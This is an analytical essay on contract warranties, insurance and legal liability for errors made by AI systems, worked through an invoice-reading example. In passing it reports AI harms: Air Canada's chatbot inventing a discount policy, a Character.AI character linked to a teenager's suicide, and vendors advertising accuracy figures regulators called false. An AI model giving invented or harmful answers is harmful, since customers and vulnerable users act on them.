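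The second vendor can remove most of this uncertainty before it quotes a price by having clerks check 400 of the customer's invoices, which costs $800. They should find about 4 errors if the error rate is 1% and about 14 if it is 3.5%. If the vendor takes eight or more errors as a sign of the higher rate, it will be wrong no more than about 5% of the time in either case. The vendor could also promise 3% instead of 2%, which would cut the expected payment to $1,500 a month without any test.

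### One bad update and 200 customers

A vendor with many customers can expect their bad months to average out if the causes are separate, such as one customer's new suppliers or another's faulty scanner. Suppose the vendor has 200 customers like this one, and each has a 5% chance every month of a fault that raises its error rate to 4% and costs the vendor $30,000. The vendor should expect ten faults a month, or $300,000 in payments. In 99 months out of 100, it will have at most 18 faults, or $540,000 in payments.

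Now suppose the only cause is a bad update, which reaches all 200 customers at once in 5% of months. The average payout is still $300,000 a month, but the vendor pays nothing in most months and $6 million in a bad one, which exceeds its monthly revenue of $4 million.

If the vendor can keep $6 million available, correlation raises the price of the promise only moderately. At a financing cost of 10% a year, the reserve adds $250 a month per customer to the expected payment of $1,500. If the vendor has only $1 million, each customer gets $5,000 of the $30,000 it is owed. A buyer should therefore ask how many other customers have the same promise and what money is available to pay claims, since neither can be learned from the vendor's error rate.

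Releasing updates in stages is the cheapest protection. If 20 customers get the new version first, a bad update costs at most $600,000 in a month. The vendor can pay clerks $1,800 a day to check 900 of those customers' invoices each day. The clerks should find about 18 errors a day if the error rate is 2% and about 36 if it is 4%, so they would notice the fault within a day or two. Rolling back the update within a week would reduce the cost to roughly $150,000 or less. Staged releases don't help when the model company changes or breaks something on its own servers, as Anthropic did in 2025, because such faults can reach all of the vendor's customers at once.

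### What lawyers report from negotiations

Some negotiated contracts now contain parts of such a warranty. In *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, the law firm Morgan Lewis reports seeing more deals with performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and duties to repair poor outputs. It also says that thresholds take a lot of time to create and that vendors are resisting some of these terms. The change is slow and mostly affects deals in which AI performs critical work.

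Morgan Lewis says in a second post, *AI Deliverables and Liability*, that the market has not settled on one approach and that broad disclaimers remain common for standardised products. These are the impressions of practitioners who give no count of contracts and who sell advice on negotiating them. The firm's clients presumably have more bargaining power than businesses that accept click-through terms, so its account is compatible with TermScout's finding that few AI vendors gave even a documentation warranty.

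Morgan Lewis recommends giving each risk to the party that controls it. A vendor that uses AI to write a software module should be responsible for a security flaw in the code it delivered, just as it would be for a human programmer's mistake. The customer should bear the risk if it changes the code without retesting it. The first remedy for an ordinary defect would be to correct it or redo the work, and damages would be subject to the general liability cap.

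Redoing the work is a useful remedy for invoice errors. The vendor can run the bad month's invoices through the repaired version, since the faulty one would mostly repeat its errors. Clerks can then check only the invoices on which the two versions disagree, and the customer may be able to stop some wrong payments and recover others from its suppliers.

One of the firm's suggested exclusions could defeat the whole warranty. It would free the vendor from claims caused by the customer's failure to carry out an agreed safeguard, such as human review. That is fair if the customer agreed to check payments above $5,000 and didn't. But if the contract requires a person to review every total, the vendor can blame any uncorrected error on the customer. The contract should specify which invoices the customer must review, and it should not require more checking than the customer intended to do when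 it decided to buy the service.

Customers' lawyers often ask for much more. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends a warranty that outputs will be accurate, along with service credits, a return to an earlier model, and a right to end the contract if the model drifts. It also suggests "supercaps", which multiply the general liability cap for particular kinds of harm. The remedies are sensible, but if the invoice vendor promised that all outputs would be accurate, it would break that promise about a thousand times in an ordinary month. The article says vendors may refuse to indemnify customers for inaccurate outputs, and advises customers to use the refusal to negotiate for error detection or human review.

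Ward and Smith's *What Makes AI Vendor Deals Different* proposes giving customers the right to test new versions before they go live, a narrower request that vendors should find easier to accept.

### Selling the work instead of the software

Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) proposes a larger change, in which vendors of AI agents sell a service they perform instead of access to software. The law firm argues that disclaimers of accuracy made some sense for chatbots because customers knew they had to check the answers. An agent is valuable because it completes a process without much checking. Companies that outsource a process to human contractors expect the contractor to answer for its staff through warranties, indemnities and service levels, but most agents still come with ordinary software contracts that promise little beyond availability.

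Under this model, the invoice vendor would sell correct totals in the customer's accounts. It would run the agent itself, employ any clerks needed to check it, and make commitments on measures such as quality and turnaround time. The customer would no longer need a separate uptime promise, because an outage would not affect them as long as the totals arrived on time.

The main attraction is that one party pays for both the errors and the checking. If an error costs $40 and a clerk's check costs $2, checking is worthwhile for any invoice with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Unlike a vendor that sells only access, a vendor that owes $40 per error has a financial reason to find those invoices, and it knows better than the customer which readings its model was unsure of. The drawbacks are a higher fee and more outsiders reading the customer's invoices, and the vendor may still insist on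 a liability cap.

If a vendor refuses to become a service provider, Faegre Drinker suggests instead adding terms on error rates, accuracy and turnaround times to the software contract. Where these are hard to measure, the firm suggests gainsharing, in which the fee depends on how much the customer saves compared with its past spending. It acknowledges that gainsharing does not solve the problem of accuracy, and wants the savings calculation to include the time customers spend reviewing the agent's work.

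Reading every invoice by hand would cost the invoice customer $100,000 a month. With the service, it pays $20,000 in fees and perhaps $8,000 for review, an apparent saving of $72,000. That saving leaves out the cost of uncorrected errors, which is another $40,000 at a 2% error rate. If the vendor earned a share of the apparent saving, it would gain from discouraging review.

### Payment for each result

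Some vendors of customer-support agents charge only for the cases the agent resolves. This pricing resembles a self-enforcing warranty, but how well it works depends on how much a failure costs the customer compared with the price of a resolved case.

If the invoice customer paid 40 cents for each correct total and nothing for incorrect ones, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% would cost the vendor $200 a month in lost fees and the customer $20,000. A money-back guarantee is stronger, but it returns at most the fee, and a refund limited to the misread invoices would again be $200. Payment by result suits work that someone can simply redo after a failure, such as a support question that the agent passes to a human.

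When a vendor is paid per result, the definition of a result matters as much as the definition of an error does in a warranty. If a support case counts as resolved when the person doesn't reply for three days, the vendor is also paid for cases where the person gave up or believed a wrong answer. Withholding the fee when the same person returns with the same problem would prevent only some of these payments.

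### European and American public contracts

Governments have more bargaining power than most customers, yet their standard contract terms don't set an error rate. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document that public bodies can attach to a contract. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has a language-model clause that took effect on October 19, 2026.

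| Subject | EU model clauses | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | An "appropriate level", with the figures left to the buyer | Reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty |
| Testing | The supplier tests before delivery against metrics and thresholds set in advance, in the buyer's own environment if asked | The government can run its own automated tests |
| Changes | A new conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Notice of material declines within seven days, and reasonable efforts to provide early access to a replacement model |
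| Remedy | Immediate correction, and default if the supplier misses a deadline set after an audit | The government can stop using the model at any time |

The European clauses leave the level of accuracy to an annex that contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy". Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the accuracy article "an empty shell" and argues that the clauses need a library of worked-out options for each annex. Sanchez-Graells expects that most public buyers will lack the skill to write their own requirements and, without such a library, will accept whatever suppliers propose.

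No general clause could supply the right figure for both an invoice reader and a system that screens job applicants, so a blank annex is partly unavoidable. Examples would still help a great deal. A public body buying the invoice reader could paste the specification's table into the annex. The other clauses would then require the supplier to comply with it until the contract ends, and allow the buyer to audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The parties have to set the price of a breach in the main contract, because the clauses don't include one.

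Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the American clause requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model so that it prioritises accuracy in response to factual questions. A contractor that did this carefully and still misread 5% of invoices would probably not be in breach. The government is protected instead by its right to test the model for truthfulness and other qualities and to suspend its use. Will also reports that if the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order, which is $60,000 on a $240,000 order.

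Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to copy the clause's treatment of updates. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The government can also run its tests on the system its own staff use, which is better than testing a separate demonstration. But Zava points out that the seven-day deadline for reporting a decline starts only when the contractor identifies it, so a contractor that doesn't look for declines has none to report. If another company retires the underlying model, the contractor only has to tell the government within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the replacement.

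These rights are more useful to the government than they would be to a small business. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the clause overrides conflicting terms in the contractor's own agreements. A private customer usually has to persuade the vendor to change its terms, and may lack the staff to run tests. For a customer in that position, a fixed payment when the software misses its promised error rate is more useful than a right to suspend the service.

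### Insurance for underperformance

A vendor that can't afford to pay out $6 million in one month can try to insure against it. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe the basic arrangement, in which an AI provider adds a performance guarantee to its product and an insurer reimburses what the provider pays out under it. Insurance makes the vendor's cost steadier but doesn't reduce it on average, because the insurer has to charge at least the average loss plus its own costs. The vendor with 200 customers would pay more than $300,000 a month in premiums.

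The German reinsurer Munich Re says it pioneered this kind of cover in 2018, describes it as suited to frequent, small losses that add up, and says it estimates the chance of underperformance from a model's past results. The insurer Mosaic also offers Munich Re's product, aiSure, with up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars of cover, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*. The Royal Gazette reports that the policy pays when a system misses an accuracy target the provider and its customer agreed in advance. This fits the invoice warranty well if the policy and the warranty use the same target and sample. If the vendor promises 2% and the policy pays only above 3%, a bad update that raises every customer's rate to 4% means the vendor must pay $3 million of the $6 million itself.

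Other triggers are less suitable. In Munich Re's example of a mortgage lender, the insurer covers losses when a model overvalues a property and a human valuer would not have. A similar policy for invoices would exclude losses from a smudged total that a clerk would also have misread, so the parties would have to establish what a clerk would have done.

Armilla, a startup that sells through the Lloyd's insurance market in London, also covers legal claims. Its 2025 policy, which grew out of an earlier warranty-style product, applies to false outputs, drift and other departures from expected behaviour (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* gives the example of Air Canada, which had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. Armilla says it would have paid if the chatbot's performance had fallen significantly below expectations.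 A single invented discount from a chatbot that otherwise performed as expected would therefore probably not be covered, although the airline would still have to honour it. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January 2026 (Armilla AI, 2026).

AIUC, another startup, combines insurance with a standard and an audit. According to Fortune (2025), independent auditors try to make an agent fail, invent facts or leak data, and the price of insurance depends on how safe the agent proves to be. The company hopes vendors will make their agents safer to get better terms, much as drivers get cheaper insurance for cars with airbags. Car insurers can base those discounts on long accident records, but an insurer of AI agents has far less data, and an audit covers only the version tested.

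These accounts come largely from companies selling the insurance, and they contain few facts about claims. Under the heading "Proven track record", Munich Re says that many AI providers use aiSure, which is evidence of sales rather than of claims paid. A buyer should ask how many claims an insurer has received, how many it paid and how long payment took.

Insurers also face the vendor's problem of correlated failure, but on a larger scale. If 50 insured vendors build on the same language model, one fault in that model can lead to claims on all 50 policies. An insurer can limit this risk by tracking how many of its policies depend on each model, much as a fire insurer avoids covering every house on one street.

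Vendors can't assume that their ordinary insurance will pay instead. Fenwick, a law firm, reports that the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Cyber policies and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional or technical work, may not help either. Coverager describes them as dealing with outages, data breaches and negligent deployment, and a vendor can miss a promised error rate without any of these.

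The National Law Review article advises customers to require the vendor to carry errors-and-omissions and cyber insurance that names the customer as an insured party. The invoice customer should ask for the same protection under any policy that pays when the software exceeds the warranted error rate. Otherwise the insurer pays the vendor, and if 200 simultaneous claims have made the vendor insolvent, the money may go to its other creditors.

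## Legal duties that a disclaimer cannot remove

A customer that can't negotiate a performance warranty still has some protection, because the law imposes duties that a vendor cannot exclude by contract. How much protection depends mostly on who suffers the loss. A business that loses money, like the invoice customer, gets the least, and consumers get more. People injured by a product get the most, partly because a disclaimer does not usually bind someone who never agreed to it.

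| Who suffers the loss | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A business customer | The vendor's own specific promises, and claims for fraud | Mostly national contract law, which varies |
| A consumer | The same, plus action against false advertising and, in some states, limits on "as is" | The Digital Content Directive, which sets a minimum quality |
| An injured person | Negligence and product liability claims under state law | The new Product Liability Directive |

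### Disclaimers and express warranties

Under Article Two, the American law on sales of goods, the words "as is" are usually enough to exclude the implied warranties. An express warranty is much harder to exclude, and a seller can give one without meaning to or using the word "warranty". A statement of fact, such as "misreads at most 2% of printed invoices", creates an express warranty if it is part of the bargain, and so does a description or a sample. Praise such as "remarkably accurate" does not. If the seller runs the software on 500 of the customer's invoices in a demonstration and presents the result as typical, it has arguably warranted that the software will read the rest about as accurately.

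If a contract contains both an express warranty and a disclaimer, a court tries to read them consistently, and if it can't, it enforces the warranty over the disclaimer. A vendor that promises a 2% error rate in the order form therefore can't cancel that promise with an "as is" clause elsewhere in the contract.

Promises made outside the contract are harder to enforce. Under the parol evidence rule, when the parties intended their written contract to be complete, neither can rely on an earlier promise that contradicts it. Hillman and Barakat give the example of Apple, which promised on its website that its Leopard operating system would let users "run Windows on your Mac", but warranted only the disc in the licence. They argue that the rule exists to keep out invented promises, and that invention is unlikely when the promise is on the seller's own website. They would ask whether a reasonable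 consumer should have expected the licence to cancel the promise. They also found disclaimers in the websites' general "terms of use" for 51 of 54 products, and consider those clearly unenforceable because a link at the bottom of a page gives too little notice.

A warranty that survives a disclaimer may still be worth little, because Article Two also lets businesses limit the remedy. But if the contract makes repair the only remedy and the vendor can't repair the product, the buyer regains the law's ordinary remedies. Courts disagree about whether a separate exclusion of consequential losses then becomes unenforceable too. If the service misreads 5% of invoices instead of 2%, the customer may be able to claim its $60,000 a month in losses or only part of its fee, depending on how the court rules.

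Consumers have somewhat more protection. Under Article Two, a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable. A few states, including Massachusetts, bar sellers from disclaiming implied warranties on consumer goods. The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act applies the same ban to any company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product, which gives cautious companies a reason not to offer one.

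### Whether hosted software counts as goods

Article Two may not apply to the invoice reader, because it covers goods and the vendor may be selling a service. In the cases that Goetz and colleagues collected, a contract to overhaul a helicopter engine counted as a service even though it included parts, and a contract to supply heating oil counted as goods even though it included delivery. A Colorado court looked at the wording of the contract, whether the goods had a separate price, how much of the total they accounted for, and whether the buyer expected to own anything. The invoice reader looks like a service by these tests, because the customer pays by the month, installs nothing and owns nothing when the contract ends.

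Software that a customer installs is harder to classify. In *Software Contracting*, a draft for the American Law Institute, O'Rourke (2007) treats it as unsettled whether software is goods or something intangible, and complains of a "legal vacuum". By then, only Virginia and Maryland had passed a uniform law written for software.

This doubt has limited effect on most business customers. If the service isn't goods, they lose implied warranties that the vendor would almost certainly have disclaimed, and ordinary contract law still enforces a promised error rate. The doubt matters most to a customer whose contract contains neither a promise about accuracy nor a valid disclaimer. Under Article Two, that customer could argue that the product was unfit for its ordinary purpose, but under the law of services it would often have to show that the vendor was careless.

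### The proposed warranty against known hidden defects

The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and academics, approved its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* in 2009. Under the Principles, anyone who supplies software for money would warrant that it has no material hidden defects that the supplier knew about at the time, and no vendor could exclude this warranty. The draft already covered software that customers use over the internet, so the invoice reader would be covered whether or not it counts as goods. But as O'Rourke notes, the Principles are not law until a court adopts them.

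A vendor of a learned model nearly always knows that some outputs will be wrong, and often knows roughly how many. Knowing this should not by itself breach the warranty. If a vendor measures an error rate of 1.5% and promises at most 2%, it has hidden nothing, and the customer has what it agreed to buy.

Suppose instead that the vendor's tests show a 5% error rate and it sells the service "as is" without giving a figure. The vendor knows about the problem, and the problem is material, since uncorrected errors would cost the customer $100,000 a month, five times the fee. It is less clear whether the problem is hidden. A clerk could check 200 invoices for $400 and would probably find about ten errors, so the vendor could argue that any sensible buyer would have noticed.

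The rule would be more useful against a narrow fault that a buyer's test is likely to miss. Suppose the vendor knows that its model misreads every invoice with a customer number printed at the bottom. None of the buyer's suppliers uses that layout during the acceptance test, so the buyer has no practical way to find the fault. Several suppliers adopt the layout later. A general warning that outputs may be inaccurate should not count as disclosure here, because the buyer would not learn from it which invoices to check.

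An obvious weakness of the rule is that it depends on what the vendor actually knew, so a vendor that never looks for narrow faults can't breach it. Extending the rule to faults the vendor should have found would remove the incentive not to look, but courts would then have to decide how much testing is enough. The rule is also hard to apply to a service supplied every day, because it depends on when the vendor knew of the fault. A customer could argue that the vendor gives the warranty again each day and must therefore disclose a fault it discovers in June, even if the contract dates from March.

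### Advertised accuracy: Workado and Pieces Technologies

Regulators can act against a false accuracy figure whatever the licence disclaims. Two American cases show how.

| | Workado | Pieces Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A detector of AI-written text | Summaries of patients' records for hospital staff |
| Advertised figure | 98% accuracy | A "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 |
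| Measured figure | About 53% on non-academic AI-written text | None made public; Texas called the claim "likely inaccurate" |
| Main duties | Make no accuracy claim without reliable evidence, keep test records, email customers | Define each published measure, explain its calculation, disclose harmful uses |
| Payment | None | None |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. In its notice *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC alleged that Workado claimed its detector worked across all types of text, although the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing and Workado's users mostly submitted marketing material. An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

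The FTC's final *Decision and Order* of August 2025 applies for 20 years to any claim Workado makes about detecting AI-written content. The proposed order would also have required the company to describe its evidence on its web pages, but the final order does not require this. The FTC also declined two advocacy groups' requests to require independent testing.

The order's list of test records is a good guide to what would have supported the claim. Workado must keep the test data, its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected uses, a record of how it kept training texts out of the test, and any statistical analysis. A test on 1,000 texts of the kind its users submit, with no more than 12 mistakes, would have supported 98% accuracy with 95% confidence. Workado should also have reported results for human and AI writing separately. If only 50 of the 1,000 texts were AI-written, a detector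 that labeled every text as human would be 95% accurate without detecting any AI writing.

A much smaller test, with only 20 texts, would have exposed the problem. A detector that is right 98% of the time gets at least 18 of the 20 right in more than 99% of tests, while one that is right 53% of the time does so in only about one test in 2,000.

The Pieces claim would have been far harder to support. Texas settled with Pieces in September 2024 under a state law against deceptive trade practices. At least four major hospitals in the state had been giving Pieces patient data in real time, according to a copy of a release from the Texas Attorney General's office. Pieces denied breaking the law. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) describes the settlement as the first of its kind by a state attorney general to involve generative AI.

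Showing that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 summaries without one, by the rule of three. A doctor who spent three minutes checking each summary would need 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. An automatic grader would not help much, because its false alarms would far outnumber such rare errors. The claim also depends on what "severe" means, which is presumably why Pieces must now define its measures. Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* that Pieces may use an independent auditor instead of disclosing its method. Rangel (2024) reports in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that the duties run through 2029.

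An invoice vendor that advertises a 2% error rate is claiming 98% accuracy, as Workado did, and needs similar evidence. But a customer that lost money by relying on a false figure would have received nothing from either settlement. It would have to bring its own legal claim, and the Texas law bars private suits by businesses with assets of $25 million or more, which probably includes most large hospitals.

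### Conformity duties for consumers in the European Union

European consumers have a right to a minimum quality, whatever the contract promises. Since January 2022, the Digital Content Directive of 2019 has applied to software and online services that consumers pay for and to many that they get in exchange for personal data, so it can cover a free chatbot.

The product must do what the contract describes. It must also suit the normal uses of such products and perform as well as a consumer can reasonably expect, given the seller's advertising. A seller can supply something worse only if it tells the consumer specifically which characteristic falls short and the consumer separately agrees. A sentence in the general terms saying that outputs may be wrong would not meet that condition.

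A wrong answer is not necessarily a breach of these duties. Consumers know that chatbots make mistakes, so a court would probably compare the product with similar ones and with its own advertising. If a household budgeting app reads receipts with 90% accuracy, the consumer has a good claim if the seller advertised 98%, but a weak one if the seller gave no figure and rival apps are no more accurate. The seller of a continuing service has to prove that the product conformed, which helps a consumer who lacks the means to check 1,000 receipts.

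The consumer can first require the seller to fix the fault, and if that fails, can get a price reduction or end the contract. Damages for other losses depend on national law. If a change makes a continuing service noticeably worse, the directive usually gives the consumer 30 days to leave without charge, compared with five business days for OpenAI's business customers. The consumer does not have this right if the seller lets them keep the old version.

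### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has also extended its product liability rules to software, including AI systems. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for the harm that defective products cause, even if nobody was careless. It applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud.

The new rules cover products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). The 1985 directive still governs older products. Because a directive works through national law, each member state has to pass its own version of the new one by the same day. Germany's version covers apps, software and AI systems from December 9 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person would generally have to rely on the older national rules for the time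 being.

A product launched earlier can still come under the new rules if it is substantially modified, because it then counts as a new product. According to the text on the legal database Lexaris, a software update or an AI system's continued learning can be a substantial modification. Routine updates do not qualify, because the change must both increase the risk and affect the product's purpose or performance in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen.

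Under the directive, a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, even if it is unfit for use. This is the most important limit for a guarantee of quality. The directive also compensates only natural persons, and only for some kinds of harm.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the owner uses it only for work |
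| Lost or corrupted data | Yes, unless the owner uses it for work |
| Purely financial loss | No |
| Privacy infringement or discrimination alone | No |
| Damage to the defective product itself | No |

The invoice customer therefore gets nothing, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. A consumer whose AI agent buys the wrong flight gets nothing either, because that loss is also purely financial. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies selling agents under their own brand are liable for harm to people but not for lost money. These companies count as manufacturers even if another company built the agent. A family whose photo app deletes its pictures does have a claim, including for the cost of recovering them, unless it can restore them for free from a backup.

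Where the directive does apply, its rules on proof suit learned models well. A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. If proving this is excessively difficult for technical reasons, such as having to explain how an AI system works internally, the court must presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely. The court must also presume the defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, most obviously with good test records.

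A manufacturer remains responsible for faults introduced by its own later updates. It can't rely on a warning alone to make a dangerous product safe, and neither a contract nor a cap in national law can limit what it owes an injured person. If the fault lies in a component, such as another company's model, the injured person can claim against both the manufacturer and that company.

Manufacturers have a defence, which may matter for AI, if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. A company might argue that no existing method could have predicted a particular failure of its model. This argument would be weak if the company's own tests had already shown such failures, even if the company could not explain them. Member states may keep or introduce laws that remove the defence, under certain conditions.

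It is less certain how courts will treat a harmful answer. Under the directive, software is a product but information is not. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court held that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that wrong advice about a medicine is also just information. The claimant would answer that the defect lies in the software that produced the advice. The claimant probably has the better argument, because the directive's preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes.

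### Court decisions on model errors

The best-known decision about a chatbot's mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned lost money. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after the airline issued a ticket. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 for the difference in fare, plus interest and fees.

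Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

The case is well known but narrow. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The tribunal applied a rule about careless statements, so a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly might win on similar facts. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal did not rule on the effect of a disclaimer. Moffatt sued Air Canada, not the supplier of the chatbot technology. A business in Air Canada's position would have to recover the money from its supplier under their contract, subject to the disclaimers and caps described earlier.

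In American injury lawsuits, plaintiffs have argued that chatbots are products. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims proceed against the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with one of the characters. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. Families suing OpenAI in California have also alleged that ChatGPT is a defective product.

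The Florida ruling only allowed the claims to go forward, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Neither a trial judge's early ruling nor a settlement binds other courts, so each court has to decide for itself what counts as a chatbot's design and what counts as its speech. The two are hard to separate in a learned model because the same training produces both. None of this would help the invoice customer, since American courts generally leave purely financial losses between businesses to contract law.

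### The case for and against mandatory warranties

Lawmakers could close these gaps by requiring every vendor to guarantee its outputs. Supporters can point out that people rarely read the terms they accept and that consumers cannot afford to measure an error rate. A vendor can measure its error rate, and it would have a reason to reduce errors if it had to pay for them. Suppose the invoice vendor could cut its error rate from 2% to 1% by spending $5,000 a month on each customer. This would save the customer $20,000 in uncorrected errors, but a vendor that owes nothing for errors gains only if the customer notices the improvement and pays for it.

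The main argument against full compensation is that it raises the price, and this argument is stronger when customers' losses differ. Suppose half the vendor's customers lose $40 per error, and the other half lose only $4 because they just archive their invoices. At a 2% error rate, full compensation would cost the vendor $40,000 a month for each customer in the first group and $4,000 for each in the second. If the vendor spread this cost evenly, everyone's monthly fee would rise from $20,000 to $42,000. The archiving customers would pay $22,000 more for protection worth $4,000, and many would leave. If they all left, the vendor would have to charge the remaining customers $60,000 each, the same as they now spend on the service and lose to errors combined.

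Vendors might also withhold useful products. A company that had to pay for every harmful medical answer could stop its chatbot from answering any medical questions, including the many it answers well. Small vendors would find it hardest to keep enough money in reserve. Even the Institute's mild proposal met resistance in 2009, when Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, then frequent opponents, jointly asked it to delay approving the Principles.

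The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over reviving such rules. One Green member said that if a phone charger explodes in someone's house, "we never call it innovative". The comparison fits injuries, which the new Product Liability Directive already covers, better than it fits a misread total, because a business can expect some errors, measure them and decide whether the software is worth its price.

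Mandatory quality rules are therefore easier to justify for consumers than for businesses that can run an acceptance test. Hillman and Barakat, writing about consumers, preferred clearer disclosure of disclaimers to a ban on them, though they called disclosure only the best of several imperfect solutions. Disclosing known faults would help both groups and cost vendors much less than guaranteeing every output. If the invoice vendor discloses that its model misreads any invoice with a number printed at the bottom, customers can send those invoices to a clerk for $2 each.
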